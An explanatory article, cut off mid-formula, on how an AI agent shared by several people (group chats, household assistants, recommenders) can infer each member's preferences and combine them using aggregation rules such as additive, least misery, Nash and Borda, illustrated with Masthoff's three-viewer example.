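# Aggregating the inferred preferences of people who share one AI agent

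## What a shared agent has to decide

A shared agent is one AI system that acts for several people at once, called its members, and whose choice affects them all. Examples include an assistant in a group chat, a kitchen speaker that picks the dinner music, and a recommender that suggests films to a family. Two fields of research bear on how a shared agent should choose. Engineers have built group recommenders since the late 1990s, and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's opinions into one decision, goes back at least to Condorcet's work of 1785. Social choice theory mostly starts from preferences that people have stated, as on a ballot, whereas a shared agent often has to guess them.

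Suppose John, Adam and Mary ask the assistant in their group chat to choose a film for the evening. John writes that he would like a thriller, Adam that he will watch anything except horror, and Mary that she will be home by eight. The assistant also has a log of what the household television has played, but no record of who was in the room.

John's request and Adam's veto are voiced preferences, which members state through requests, votes or ratings. Mary has said nothing about films, so the agent has only inferred preferences for her, which it estimates from behaviour, conversation or the tastes of similar people. It also has to infer a lot about the two men. John has not said which thriller he wants or how much a comedy would disappoint him, and Adam may have said "anything" out of politeness.

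To compare films, the agent needs something like a number for how much each member would like each one. This number is the agent's estimated utility of an option for that member. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the members' preferences into one group choice. A language model may never compute such numbers explicitly, but any film it picks will suit some members better than others, and the notation shows that tradeoff.

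### The objective and what it leaves open

Call the members $i = 1, \dots, n$ and the options $a$. Write $\hat u_i(a)$ for the estimated utility of option $a$ to member $i$, $w_i \ge 0$ for the weight that member $i$ carries, and $F$ for the set of permitted actions. The simplest objective is to choose the permitted action with the largest weighted sum:

$$\max_{a \in F} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \hat u_i(a)$$

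*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same formula for assistants built on language models. In this version, an action can be a reply, the use of a software tool or a decision about whether to disclose something. The permitted set excludes following a junior person's request over a senior person's conflicting one, and revealing private information to someone who has no right to it. For the film evening, $F$ might exclude films that no one in the house can stream and any reply that reveals what Mary told the assistant in private. $F$ can also include asking Mary what she would like.

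The formula takes the weights as given. In their tests, Yang and colleagues fix the weights, the utilities and the permitted set in advance, and they leave the more general question of how an agent should weigh people's preferences to future work. Equal weights are the obvious default, but they aren't always right. In *Group modeling* (2004), a study of how a television might choose programmes for several viewers, Masthoff suggests that it may be fair to please one viewer more than the others on that viewer's birthday. Masthoff also describes INTRIGUE, a system that recommends sights to tourist groups, whose designers gave extra weight to children and disabled people.

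The agent also has to choose how to combine the utilities, and adding them up is only one option. For example, an agent might estimate that a thriller has a utility of 9 for John, 2 for Adam, and 8 for Mary, and that a comedy has a utility of 6 for each of them. With equal weights, the thriller wins by 19 to 18. If Adam's weight is doubled, the comedy wins by 24 to 21. The comedy also wins with equal weights if the agent picks the film that is best for the least happy viewer, whose utility is 6 for the comedy and 2 for the thriller.

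Less obviously, the agent also has to decide how to scale people's utilities and what to assume when it lacks evidence about someone. Multiplying all of Adam's utilities by two has the same effect as doubling his weight, so "equal weights" means little until the agent has put everyone's utilities on a common scale. What the agent knows about a person also affects how much that person counts. If it has no evidence about Mary and guesses 7 for both films, the thriller gets 18 and the comedy 19. Mary's liking for thrillers had decided the choice, but now it has no effect on the result, even though her weight hasn't changed.

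### Where the problem occurs today

The problem first arose in group recommenders. When Masthoff surveyed the field, the three main systems were INTRIGUE; MusicFX, which chose background music for whoever was exercising in a company's fitness centre; and PolyLens, which extended a film recommender for individuals to groups that users set up. Nobody had yet established how well any of the three combined its users' tastes, or what difference another method would have made.

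Two widely used chat assistants gained group chats in late 2025 and lost them in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced chats to which a user could invite up to twenty people, and suggested using them for "finding a restaurant that fits everyone's tastes". The announcement does not explain how ChatGPT would weigh one person's taste against another's. In group chats, ChatGPT neither used nor added to its personal memory, the notes it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. Its only evidence about each member was their name, photo and messages, and any instructions written for the group.

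Some users disliked this. One, in a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum, complained that ChatGPT treated a group's creator like a stranger, and proposed that it load only the creator's memory. That would protect the other members' privacy, but the agent would know a lot about one person and almost nothing about the rest, so the product's design would create the difficulty Mary has in the film example.

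Nobody has been able to create or join a ChatGPT group chat since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI said it closed them to simplify the product, so the closure is poor evidence about how well ChatGPT chose for groups. *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a later shared product, ChatGPT Space, which centres on documents and lets people and AI edit the same pages. Memory for individuals has meanwhile improved. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT had begun to update its stored memories as time passes.

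Microsoft's version followed a similar course. Microsoft (2025) launched Groups, which let up to 32 people share a chat with its Copilot assistant. Copilot proposed options and tallied votes. Tallying votes is an explicit aggregation rule that needs only the preferences people state. On August 18, 2026, Microsoft began updating accounts to turn each group chat into a one-to-one conversation with Copilot.

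Some workplaces already use shared agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single instance of the company's model Claude that serves everyone in a channel of the workplace chat program Slack. What Claude learns in public channels is available across the whole workspace, each private channel has a separate memory, and memory "accumulates for the team rather than for any individual", as Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* puts it. Anyone in the channel can redirect a task that a colleague started and correct or delete what Claude has stored. Since August, Claude has also used its memory and the wider channel to decide when to speak unasked, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026). Claude makes this decision for the group too, since an interruption that helps one person may distract the others.

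A request can still bring in one member's information. According to the reference page *Claude Tag*, since September 2026 a member's personal connectors, which link to that person's accounts in other software, have also worked for requests made in a channel.

OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents comparable agents, which a team builds once, uses together in ChatGPT or Slack, and improves by correcting them in conversation. These agents have their own memory. In ChatGPT Business, OpenAI ties a person's ChatGPT memories to their individual account, and nobody can transfer them to another user in the workspace. The team's agent and a colleague's personal assistant therefore work from different records.

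Household devices do more to distinguish between their users. Amazon says that when voice recognition is set up, its Alexa+ assistant identifies who asked for music and picks songs based on that person's taste rather than on what the whole household has been playing. Google offers much the same feature on shared speakers. When a guest whose voice isn't recognised asks for music, a Google speaker uses the default music service of the first person who enrolled their voice.

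In terms of the formula, these devices mostly avoid aggregation by giving the speaker a weight of one and everyone else in earshot a weight of zero. For example, *Learn more about Ask Home*, Google's guide to the assistant in its home-control app, describes how a user who has saved a favourite colour can tell the assistant to set the living room lights to it. The assistant then applies one person's preference to a room that everyone shares.

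Choosing food comes closer to a real group decision. PPC Land reports that Alexa+ can store dietary preferences and recommend restaurants or recipes that accommodate several family members. Even here, the permitted set may determine part of the choice, because an allergy removes dishes from it before the agent weighs anyone's tastes.

### Why chat models assume one user

A language model can easily read a conversation among three people, but its developers trained it to satisfy one person. Yang and colleagues trace this focus on one person to the message format and the training objective.

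Chat models receive a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role. The usual roles are system (for the developer's standing instructions), user and assistant. When John, Adam and Mary all write, the software around the model typically puts their messages under the single user role, with each person's name as ordinary text before their words. A format made for groups would give each person a separate role.

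Training adds a second limit. Developers first fine-tune a model on example conversations, which teaches it one pattern of response to a given context. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to produce answers that earn a high reward, typically a single number per answer. An answer that delights John and annoys Adam gets one combined score. Yang and colleagues conclude that such models have no explicit representation of who each user is, of trade-offs between users, or of which information belongs to whom. They warn that when users conflict, a model may favor the most assertive wording or whoever appears most often.

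They also point out that many systems with several human participants serve only one of them. If an assistant asks Adam and Mary when they are free to arrange the evening John wants, it treats them as sources of information. Economists call the person an agent acts for its principal. This assistant has one principal, John, while a shared agent has several.

It is unclear how much of the trouble comes from the format itself. None of the interfaces Yang and colleagues tested offered separate roles for different users, so they could try several ways of labelling speakers within the text but could not measure the effect of separate roles. They found that even leading models among the 26 they tested often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted.

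### Three viewers and ten items

The names John, Adam and Mary come from Masthoff, whose example has become a convenient test case for aggregation rules. A television has ten items to choose from, labelled A to J, and each viewer has rated every item from 1 (really hates it) to 10 (really likes it).

| Item | John | Adam | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 |
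| D | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Masthoff asks what a television should show three viewers, John, Mary and Adam, if there is time for only one item, and what it should show if there is time for two or more. All three rate item F above item G, so it is hard to defend showing G first. It is less clear whether to show item A, because John and Mary give it the top mark and Adam gives it the lowest.

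The problem looks simpler in the table than it is, as Masthoff acknowledges, because the ratings there are already known and accurate. A working agent has to infer the ratings, compare and combine them, act on the result, and then repeat the process.

Inferring means working out who is present and what each of them likes. Tastes can depend on company. Masthoff gives the example of a teenager who happily watches a programme with younger siblings but would not want to see it with friends. Comparing means putting the members' scores on one scale, since a 7 from Pete, who is negative about everything, may be higher praise than a 9 from Tim, who likes everything. The agent then combines the scores with an aggregation rule, and errors from either earlier step affect the result.

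An agent can act without imposing a choice. Masthoff's television plays what it selects, but most recommenders let people pick from a list, and a conversational agent can also stop and ask. The agent then decides again with new evidence about what people enjoyed, a history of who got their way, and sometimes a different group. Masthoff suggests that if one viewer is a child who has to go to bed early, that child's preferences should probably count for more while the child is still in the room.

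## Inferring each person's preferences from shared records

Masthoff's example labels each of its thirty ratings with a person's name, but the television log in John, Adam and Mary's house doesn't record who watched each programme. Before the agent can estimate what Mary likes, it has to decide which entries are hers. This step is called attribution, and mistakes in it carry over into the estimates.

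### Shared accounts and household devices

Many people leave records like this. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) surveyed people about streaming platforms that allow several profiles per account, and about 95% of participants (143 people) said they shared an account. Separate profiles don't fully solve the problem. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues, 2014) points out that people find log-in screens a nuisance, especially on a television with no keyboard.

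A provider may not know how many people use an account. In *Estimating the number of household TV profiles based in customer behaviour*, Palma, McClean and colleagues (2025) studied 228 British Telecom customers. The set-top boxes recorded what a household watched, but not who was watching or whether they were alone. From 17 monthly features, such as session length and channel switching, the researchers estimated an average of 4.87 viewing profiles per household. When they compressed the same features into four, the average rose to 9.16, and they had no true count to check either estimate against.

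Ratings give an agent more to work with. Zhang and colleagues model the rating $r_j$ that person $i$ gives film $j$ as

$$r_j = p_i \cdot v_j + z_i + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a list of numbers describing the film, $p_i$ is a matching list describing how much the person likes each characteristic, $z_i$ is how generously the person rates films in general, and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. If two people with different tastes share an account, a single profile $p$ fitted to all their ratings may describe neither of them, so the remedy is to fit two profiles. One tested algorithm assigns each rating to one of two people at random and fits a profile to each person's ratings. It then moves every rating to the profile that predicts it better, refits, and repeats.

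To test this, they merged the ratings within 272 real two-person households, for which they knew who had rated what, and within 300 artificial households made by pairing strangers on Netflix. The algorithm separated the two people better than chance in 41% of the real households and 88% of the artificial ones. The Netflix users had each rated at least 500 films, which probably explains part of the gap, but people who live together may also have similar tastes. If they do, mistaking one for the other does less harm.

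Even if the agent separates two people's records perfectly, it still needs some other clue, such as a voice or a login, to learn which records are Mary's.

Later methods use timing. *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) describes one for internet television that divides the day into periods, treats each period's log as a separate "virtual user", and merges similar ones. *DisenReason* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does not assume, as other methods do, that every account has the same number of users. Its model infers one user at a time, subtracts that user's pattern from the account's, and stops when the next user is too similar to one it has already inferred. It predicted an account's next item better than earlier methods did, but a model can do this well even if its inferred users don't match the actual people.

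Voice is a more direct clue to who is using a household device. The home assistant in *Homebot* (2026) offers optional speaker recognition to separate information about the household, such as schedules and device names, from information about one member. The speaker recogniser in *HyVox* (2026) identified the right member 96.6% of the time in households of eight. Telling guests from members is harder. A device that keeps the acceptance threshold suited to a household of two mistakes 32.1% of guests for members once twenty people have enrolled.

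Knowing who is speaking helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent uses the right person's preferences. *AFA* (Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues, 2026) studies "persona confusion", in which one resident's history leaks into another's answers. It simulated 15 pairs of people taking turns with one assistant, and checked whether each answer was closer to the right person's profile or the other's. Guessing would score 50%. With everyone's history pooled, the assistant scored 35.7%. For example, a rock fan who asked about clothes got advice about pastel hair colours, drawn from the other user's earlier chat. When the system kept separate histories and profiles and always had the speaker's correct identity, the score rose to 61.3%. The measure compares the general meaning of texts and is probably noisy, but the remaining errors can't come from misidentifying the speaker.

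A voice also identifies only the person who speaks. If John asks for a film while Mary reads on the sofa, the device has no evidence that Mary is there.

### Who said what in a group chat

Attribution in a group chat goes wrong when the agent condenses a long history into memory, even though every original message has an author. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with synthetic workplace chats in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. A program chose who would write next, to whom and about what, and a language model wrote the message in that person's style. The program also added mistakes, disagreements and reversed decisions.

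Each test question comes from a particular member, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. An engineer and a manager may use different words for the same thing, and a question about "my" deadline has a different answer for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three memory systems and for BM25, a simple keyword search over the raw messages.

| Question type | BM25 | Mem0 | A-Mem | Hindsight |
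|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking distant messages | 40.1 | 22.0 | 35.2 | 42.3 |
| Decisions that changed | 25.2 | 4.7 | 22.4 | 17.8 |
| Terms that vary by role | 14.2 | 11.3 | 26.4 | 37.7 |
| First-person questions | 40.8 | 20.4 | 46.9 | 40.8 |
| Dates and order | 54.9 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 54.9 |
| Facts nobody mentioned | 78.0 | 82.6 | 67.9 | 77.1 |
| Average | 43.2 | 25.7 | 35.1 | 46.0 |

The scores are low partly by design, because the test includes only questions that a baseline search agent had failed to answer. The comparison between systems is more informative. Keyword search beat four of the five memory systems tested, even though this filter should, if anything, have put it at a disadvantage.

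Yang, Lai and colleagues blame two design choices carried over from single-user assistants. Memory systems use a person's identity to keep stores separate, but don't attach it to each fact. They also resolve conflicting statements by overwriting the older one. That makes sense when Mary changes her mind, but if Mary likes thrillers and Adam doesn't, both statements are true and the agent needs to keep both.

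A memory system can also record who said something but lose track of whom it was about. *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stores the two separately. In "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", Alice is the source and Bob is the person concerned. This matters for preferences because John's remark that Mary loves horror is weaker evidence about Mary than her own request would be. The system also keeps the original messages. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 47.9% on GroupMemBench, against 44.6% for keyword search. With GPT-5.6-luna, keyword search did better, scoring 46.2% against 42.7%. Mem0 scored between 20% and 22% with these newer models, so its poor result in the original test wasn't just due to an older model.

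A system can also remember a preference but fail to use it. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 50 real group chats, with about 80,000 messages, in which people had talked to a deployed assistant. The systems had to recall facts from the chats and carry out open-ended requests that depended on them. In one chat about planning a trip, for example, a member had said that a window seat would be nice, and a good reminder about booking tickets had to take that into account. The best memory system recalled 62% of the facts tested but scored only 0.247 out of 1 on requests. The same underlying model, given the whole chat, recalled slightly less (57%) but scored 0.431 on requests. The model given the whole chat scored 0.505 when a request depended on a single memory and 0.303 when memories conflicted, as they often do when several people are making plans.

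### From evidence to an estimate

Once the agent has decided which evidence is Mary's, it must estimate her utilities from it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that stated preferences are often highly informative but sparse, so developers also rely on behaviour. An implicit rating is a score that the agent derives from behaviour, such as the share of a film that someone watched. Such ratings are easy to collect but can be easily misread. Mary may stop a film halfway because she dislikes it or because the phone rang, and she may let one play to the end after falling asleep.

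Collaborative filtering predicts a person's missing ratings from the ratings of people with similar tastes. If Mary has never rated a thriller, but people who share her other tastes tend to like them, the agent predicts that she will too. In the rating model above, the agent learns a film's list of numbers, $v_j$, from everyone who rated the film, and Mary's list, $p_i$, from the few films she has rated. It then multiplies the two to predict her rating of a film she has never seen.

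With only a few observations, an agent that takes them at face value will overreact. Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards an average:

$$\hat u_i = \mu + \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,(\bar x_i - \mu)$$

Here $\bar x_i$ is the average of the $n$ observations of person $i$, and $\mu$ is the average across people. The estimate keeps a share $n/(n+\lambda)$ of the deviation of $\bar x_i$ from $\mu$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much evidence the agent needs before it treats someone as different from everyone else. When $n = \lambda$, the estimate keeps half the deviation. Suppose the average rating for thrillers is 6, $\lambda$ is 4, and Mary has given a 9 to the only thriller she has rated. Her estimate is $6 + \tfrac{1}{5} \times 3 = 6.6$. With four ratings averaging 9 it would be 7.5, and with 36 ratings at the same average it would be 8.7.

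The right $\lambda$ depends on how noisy the evidence is and how much people differ. Suppose single observations vary around a person's true liking with variance $\sigma^2$, and true likings vary between people with variance $\tau^2$. If both follow normal distributions, $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ gives the smallest expected squared error. An agent should therefore use a larger $\lambda$ for ambiguous evidence such as viewing time than for careful ratings. In practice, developers can hold back some observations and choose the $\lambda$ that predicts them best.

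In a group, shrinkage gives more influence to members with more recorded ratings. If John has rated 36 thrillers at an average of 9 and Mary has rated one at 9, their estimates are 8.7 and 6.6, though they may like thrillers equally. If the agent sets $\mu$ to the household's average instead of the public's, it assumes that Mary, for whom it has little data, is like John and Adam.

Shrinkage also can't correct misattribution. Suppose Mary's true rating for thrillers is 4, John's is 9, and four in ten of the ratings under her name are his. Her observed average tends towards $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6$. As $n$ grows, the agent shrinks this average less and becomes more confident in an estimate that is 2 points too high.

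Language models can also estimate preferences by writing a profile in words. In Al-Ratrout and colleagues' system, a model reads each thing a user says, adds any new trait or preference to that user's profile, and replaces entries that the new remark contradicts. Such a profile can include details that a rating can't, such as "likes thrillers, but not before bed". However, it usually has nothing corresponding to $n$, so a passing remark may count as much as a ten-year habit. Al-Ratrout and colleagues also warn that a preference a person has dropped without saying so may stay in the profile indefinitely. When their system had no initial profiles and had to build them from conversation alone, it scored only 41% after 20 turns.

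### How accurate the estimates are

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people describe their own preferences better than an AI agent can infer them from past choices. In the study, 267 adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf. They then made 13 new choices, which two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict. One agent saw the person's earlier choices and the other saw the written instructions.

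The agent given the choices was right 74% of the time, and the agent given the instructions was right 71% of the time. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the instructions, and each additional choice helped less, roughly as expected from the shrinkage formula.

These differences are small, and an agent that knew nothing about the person was already right 65% of the time. Most of the accuracy came from what people have in common, and seeing 13 of a person's choices added nine percentage points. The problem with the instructions seems to be how people write them, since an agent using a description Claude wrote from the same choices scored 73%. Leaving out ties, only 56% of people picked the agent that worked better for them, which isn't reliably better than chance. A shared agent therefore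 can't simply let each member decide whether it should follow their instructions or infer their preferences from their choices.

The agent also has to decide what to do when the two kinds of evidence conflict. Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds, and when these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Two households with identical evidence could therefore get different estimates because they use different assistants.

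A lottery choice is unusually clear evidence of a preference because the agent sees both options and which one the person took. Ordinary records of behaviour are much less clear. In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) tested whether web agents could learn preferences from browsing. They defined ten fictional users with twelve preferences each, such as preferring to drive, and had an AI model play each user while browsing a shop, a forum and a map. They then gave other agents vague tasks, such as estimating a travel time, that the agents could complete correctly only by inferring the user's preference from the browsing records.

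When GPT-5 read all of a user's records and wrote a profile, it recovered 51.67% of the true profile on average. This overstates how well it inferred preferences, because the records included the reasoning of the model that played the user, and that model had been told the preference. Two people who saw 60 of the records without this reasoning identified the preference 85.83% of the time, so most of the evidence needed was in the records. In the main test, agents had to search the records themselves. The best agent completed 15.62% of the tasks, compared with 7.71% for the same model without any records and 82.92% when it was told the relevant preference. With the records, it acted in line with the right preference in 27.71% of its attempts, so it often failed the task even after guessing the preference correctly.

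Both experiments gave the agent evidence from one known person. A shared agent has to infer preferences from records that may mix evidence from several people.

### What silence means

Often the agent has no evidence about a member's view of an option. Suppose John proposes a thriller in the chat instead of a comedy, and Mary doesn't reply. As in the earlier example, the thriller has a utility of 9 for John and 2 for Adam, and the comedy has a utility of 6 for both. The result depends on how the agent interprets Mary's silence.

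| Reading of Mary's silence | Her utilities (thriller, comedy) | Totals (thriller, comedy) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: she is happy with John's idea | 8, 6 | 19, 18 |
| Indifference: she likes both equally | 6, 6 | 17, 18 |
| Deference: she would rather have the comedy but won't argue | 4, 7 | 15, 19 |
| Absence: she won't be there | none | 11, 12 |

The numbers for Mary are illustrative, but the thriller wins only if her silence means agreement. An agent that treats silence as consent will therefore favour whoever makes the first proposal. If Mary hasn't seen the message, her silence carries no information about her preferences, and the agent should keep its previous estimate.

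A person may also have no preference yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant had at least one question they could not answer without first seeing examples or reading an explanation. After seeing examples, people could state a preference in 85% of these cases, and after an explanation in 75%. Recording such a person as indifferent would be a mistake, because they may care a lot once they see the options.

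To handle gaps in the records well, an agent has to notice when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with four models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B. They gave each model written preferences and asked questions that the preferences either answered or left open. For instance, if Adam ranks both comedies and documentaries above horror, we can't tell whether he prefers one of the two to the other. This differs from a tie, where Adam has compared the two and likes them equally.

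The models did much worse on the open questions, and in several settings almost never identified them as unanswerable. They did best when an item was missing from a list, and worst when they had to work out that the stated preferences didn't imply a comparison. They often filled the gap with unstated assumptions. When asked which of two bundles of items someone would prefer, all four models nearly always chose the one containing the person's favourite item, even when it held only that item and the other held twenty. An agent that plans a family's weekend this way might give up a full programme for the one activity that someone ranked first.

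Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped, but it also led Claude to choose that option when the preferences were enough to answer the question. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The tests also used explicit lists of preferences, and a model that can spot a gap in a list may still misread a person who goes quiet in a chat. The safest response is often to ask Mary, though she may give a polite rather than candid answer in front of John and Adam.

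### Alone and in company

An accurate estimate of what Mary likes on her own may still be wrong when she watches with the others. Like Masthoff's teenager, whose tastes depend on who else is watching, Mary might enjoy a frightening film more with others, or avoid a romance that she would happily watch alone. Nielsen's audience panels record who is in the room, so researchers can compare viewing alone with viewing in groups, but most shared agents have no such record.

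To account for the effect of company, the agent would need a separate estimate of Mary's preferences for each set of people she might be with. In a household of four, she has eight possible sets of companions, including being alone, so the agent has little evidence about each. Shrinkage can help here too, if the agent starts each estimate from Mary's general taste and adjusts it as it observes more evenings with that group.

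Those evenings are poor evidence of her taste, however, because she chose what to watch jointly with John and Adam. If the three of them always watch comedies, Mary may love comedies, or she may have given up on suggesting anything else. An agent that counts each evening as Mary's vote for comedy will mistake the group's past compromises for her preferences and use them to justify further compromises.

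## Rules for combining individual preferences

Once an agent has estimated each member's utility for every option, it needs an aggregation rule to turn those estimates into one choice. The rule treats a number the same way wherever it came from, so a predicted rating counts as much as one a member entered. *From Group Recommendations to Group Formation* (Basu Roy, Lakshmanan and Liu, 2015), for example, uses one symbol for both the ratings people give and the ratings a system predicts.

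### What each rule chooses

Masthoff worked out how a range of rules would order the ten items that John, Adam and Mary rated. The table gives each rule's formula and top item. In the formulas, $u_i(a)$ is member $i$'s rating of item $a$.

| Rule | Score of item $a$ | Top item |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $\sum_i u_i(a)$ | E and F (26) |
| Nash (product) | $\prod_i u_i(a)$ | F (648, against 630 for E) |
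| Least misery | $\min_i u_i(a)$ | F (8) |
| Most pleasure | $\max_i u_i(a)$ | A, E and I (10) |
| Average without misery | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i(a)$, leaving out items that anyone rates below 4 | E and F (8.67) |
| Approval | Number of members who rate $a$ above 6 | E and F (3) |
| Plurality | Number of members for whom $a$ is a favourite | A (2) |
| Borda | Total points, where each member gives $a$ one point per item ranked below it, and tied items share points | F (20.5, against 19 for E) |
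| Copeland | Number of items $a$ beats by majority, minus the number it loses to | E (8, against 7 for A) |

Item F does well under most of these rules because all three viewers like it. The rules differ most over A, which John and Mary rate 10 and Adam rates 1.

The additive rule picks the option with the highest total rating, so a large gain for some members can outweigh a loss for another. In the earlier film example, the thriller (9, 2 and 8) beat the comedy (6 for everyone) by 19 to 18. Masthoff warns that a viewer with minority tastes might lose every time, especially in a large group, where one person's rating has little effect on the total.

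Least misery scores each option by its lowest individual rating, which protects the least happy member, and would choose the comedy. PolyLens, a film recommender for groups, used this rule on the assumption that a small group is as happy as its least happy member. But the rule lets one person block something everyone else loves. Felfernig, Atas and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithms for Group Recommendation*, add that it may select items that nobody hates but nobody really likes. For example, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 beats one rated 10, 4 and 10. The rule is also sensitive to errors in the inferred ratings. If the agent underestimates one of three members' ratings by 3 points, the average falls by 1, but the minimum can fall by 3.

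The Nash rule, which multiplies everyone's utilities, is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose theory of bargaining uses the same product. It falls between the additive and least-misery rules. Raising Adam's utility from 2 to 4 doubles the product, and so does raising John's from 5 to 10, so an extra point counts for more when it goes to someone whose utility is low. The comedy wins by 216 to 144. However, enough enthusiasm from the others can outweigh one person's dislike. For example, a film rated 10, 3 and 10 would score 300 and beat the comedy.

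Most pleasure scores each item by its highest individual rating, so A ties for first place despite Adam's 1. Average without misery excludes any item that someone rates below a floor, then picks the one with the highest average. The designer's choice of floor can change the result. Adam's rating of 3 rules out item I if the floor is 4, but not if it is 3. MusicFX, the fitness-centre system, used a version of this rule. People rated music stations from −2 to +2, and the system added 2 to each rating and squared the result to widen the gap between popular and less popular stations. It then picked at random from the top few, favouring higher scores, so that it would not always play the same station.

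Approval also depends on a threshold. If viewers approve of everything they rate above 5 instead of 6, D, H and J join the tie between E and F.

Plurality, Borda and Copeland use only the order in which each person ranks the items. In an ordinary plurality election, John would have to choose one of his three favourites, A, E and I. Masthoff's television has every viewer's ratings, so it gives each viewer a vote for every joint favourite, and A wins with votes from John and Mary. The result would be the same if Adam rated A at 8, because A still wouldn't be one of his favourites. Borda also counts the rest of Adam's ranking, and A gets no points from him because he ranks it last.

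The choice between a mean and a median also matters. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) lists the median as one way to implement the additive approach. A's median rating is 10, the highest of any item, so the median version picks A. A developer might prefer medians because one badly inferred rating has little effect on them, but for the same reason a strong and genuine dislike may have no effect.

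Designers can also choose something between these rules. Puthiva Parambath, Vijayakumar and Chawla (2018) show in *SAGA* that least misery, most pleasure, the average and plurality are special cases of one formula. The formula also covers ordered weighted averages, which sort the members' utilities from lowest to highest and give each position a weight. Putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives least misery, and equal weights give the average. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from lowest to highest, F scores 8.5, E 8.2 and A 5.5.

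### Penalising disagreement

Another approach is to mix the average with a penalty for disagreement. *Group recommendation semantics and efficiency* (2009) proposed scoring items on both, and reported from a user study that including disagreement was critical to good group recommendations. A simple version is

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar u(a) - c\, d(a)$$

Here $\bar u(a)$ is the average utility, $d(a)$ is the average gap between pairs of members, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. For E the gaps are 3, 2 and 1, so $d = 2$. For F they are 0, 1 and 1, so $d = 0.67$. E and F have the same average utility, so any penalty ranks F above E.

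A large penalty for disagreement can make everyone worse off. All three viewers rate H (8, 9, 6) above G (6, 6, 5), but they disagree more about H. With $c = 2$, G scores 4.33 and H scores 3.67, so an agent choosing between the two would pick G, which everyone likes less. Least misery and the Nash rule also favour the less happy members, but neither would choose G over H.

### Unequal weights

A family might want to give more weight to a child, a guest or the person who is paying. Masthoff suggests that visitors may have more influence than residents, and that adults may have more influence later in the day. At the extreme, one person's ratings decide the choice, and the others' ratings only break ties. If that person is Adam, the choice is F.

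*An Analysis of Group Recommendation Strategies* (Berkovsky and Freyne, 2010) compared several ways to weight family members' preferences, using recipe ratings from families on a health website. In one scheme, the adult who had signed the family up got a weight of 0.5, a partner 0.3 and each child 0.1, on the assumption that children were less interested in the site. If John were the applicant, Mary the partner and Adam the child, E would score 8.4, A 8.1 and F 7.8, so A, which Adam hates, would overtake F, which all three like.

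Berkovsky and Freyne's most accurate scheme weighted each person in proportion to how many recipes they had rated. It scored 0.343 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.289 for equal weights. However, the measure was based on how well predictions matched the ratings people had given, and people who rated more recipes supplied more of the test cases. This gave an advantage to a scheme that favoured them, so the result is weak evidence that active members should count for more when choosing meals for a group.

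*A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (Mokhtari and Smits, 2026) gives priority to members who adapt least to company. When a group contains both more and less adaptable members, the system makes a shortlist using least misery among the less adaptable, then ranks the shortlist by the average for the rest. Mokhtari and Smits tested the system on simulated groups. In a real household, it might misclassify a powerful member as inflexible. If John always chooses the film, he will watch the same things in company as he does alone, so the system would class him as unable to adapt and give him priority again.

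Weights also need different treatment under different rules. Multiplying Adam's utilities by 5 gives him more influence under the additive rule but less under least misery. The thriller's utilities become 9, 10 and 8, with a minimum of 8, while the comedy's become 6, 30 and 6, with a minimum of 6. The agent would choose the thriller, which Adam dislikes, because his utility is no longer the lowest for either film. Under the Nash rule, multiplying doesn't change the choice, so a designer has to use weights as exponents, as in $\prod_i u_i(a)^{w_i}$.

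### Merging profiles or merging recommendations

An agent can combine people at two points. In profile merging, it first builds one profile for the group and then predicts what that imaginary person would like. In list merging, it makes predictions for each member and combines those. Let $f(p, a)$ be the utility that a recommender predicts for option $a$ from profile $p$. With weighted averages, the two methods are

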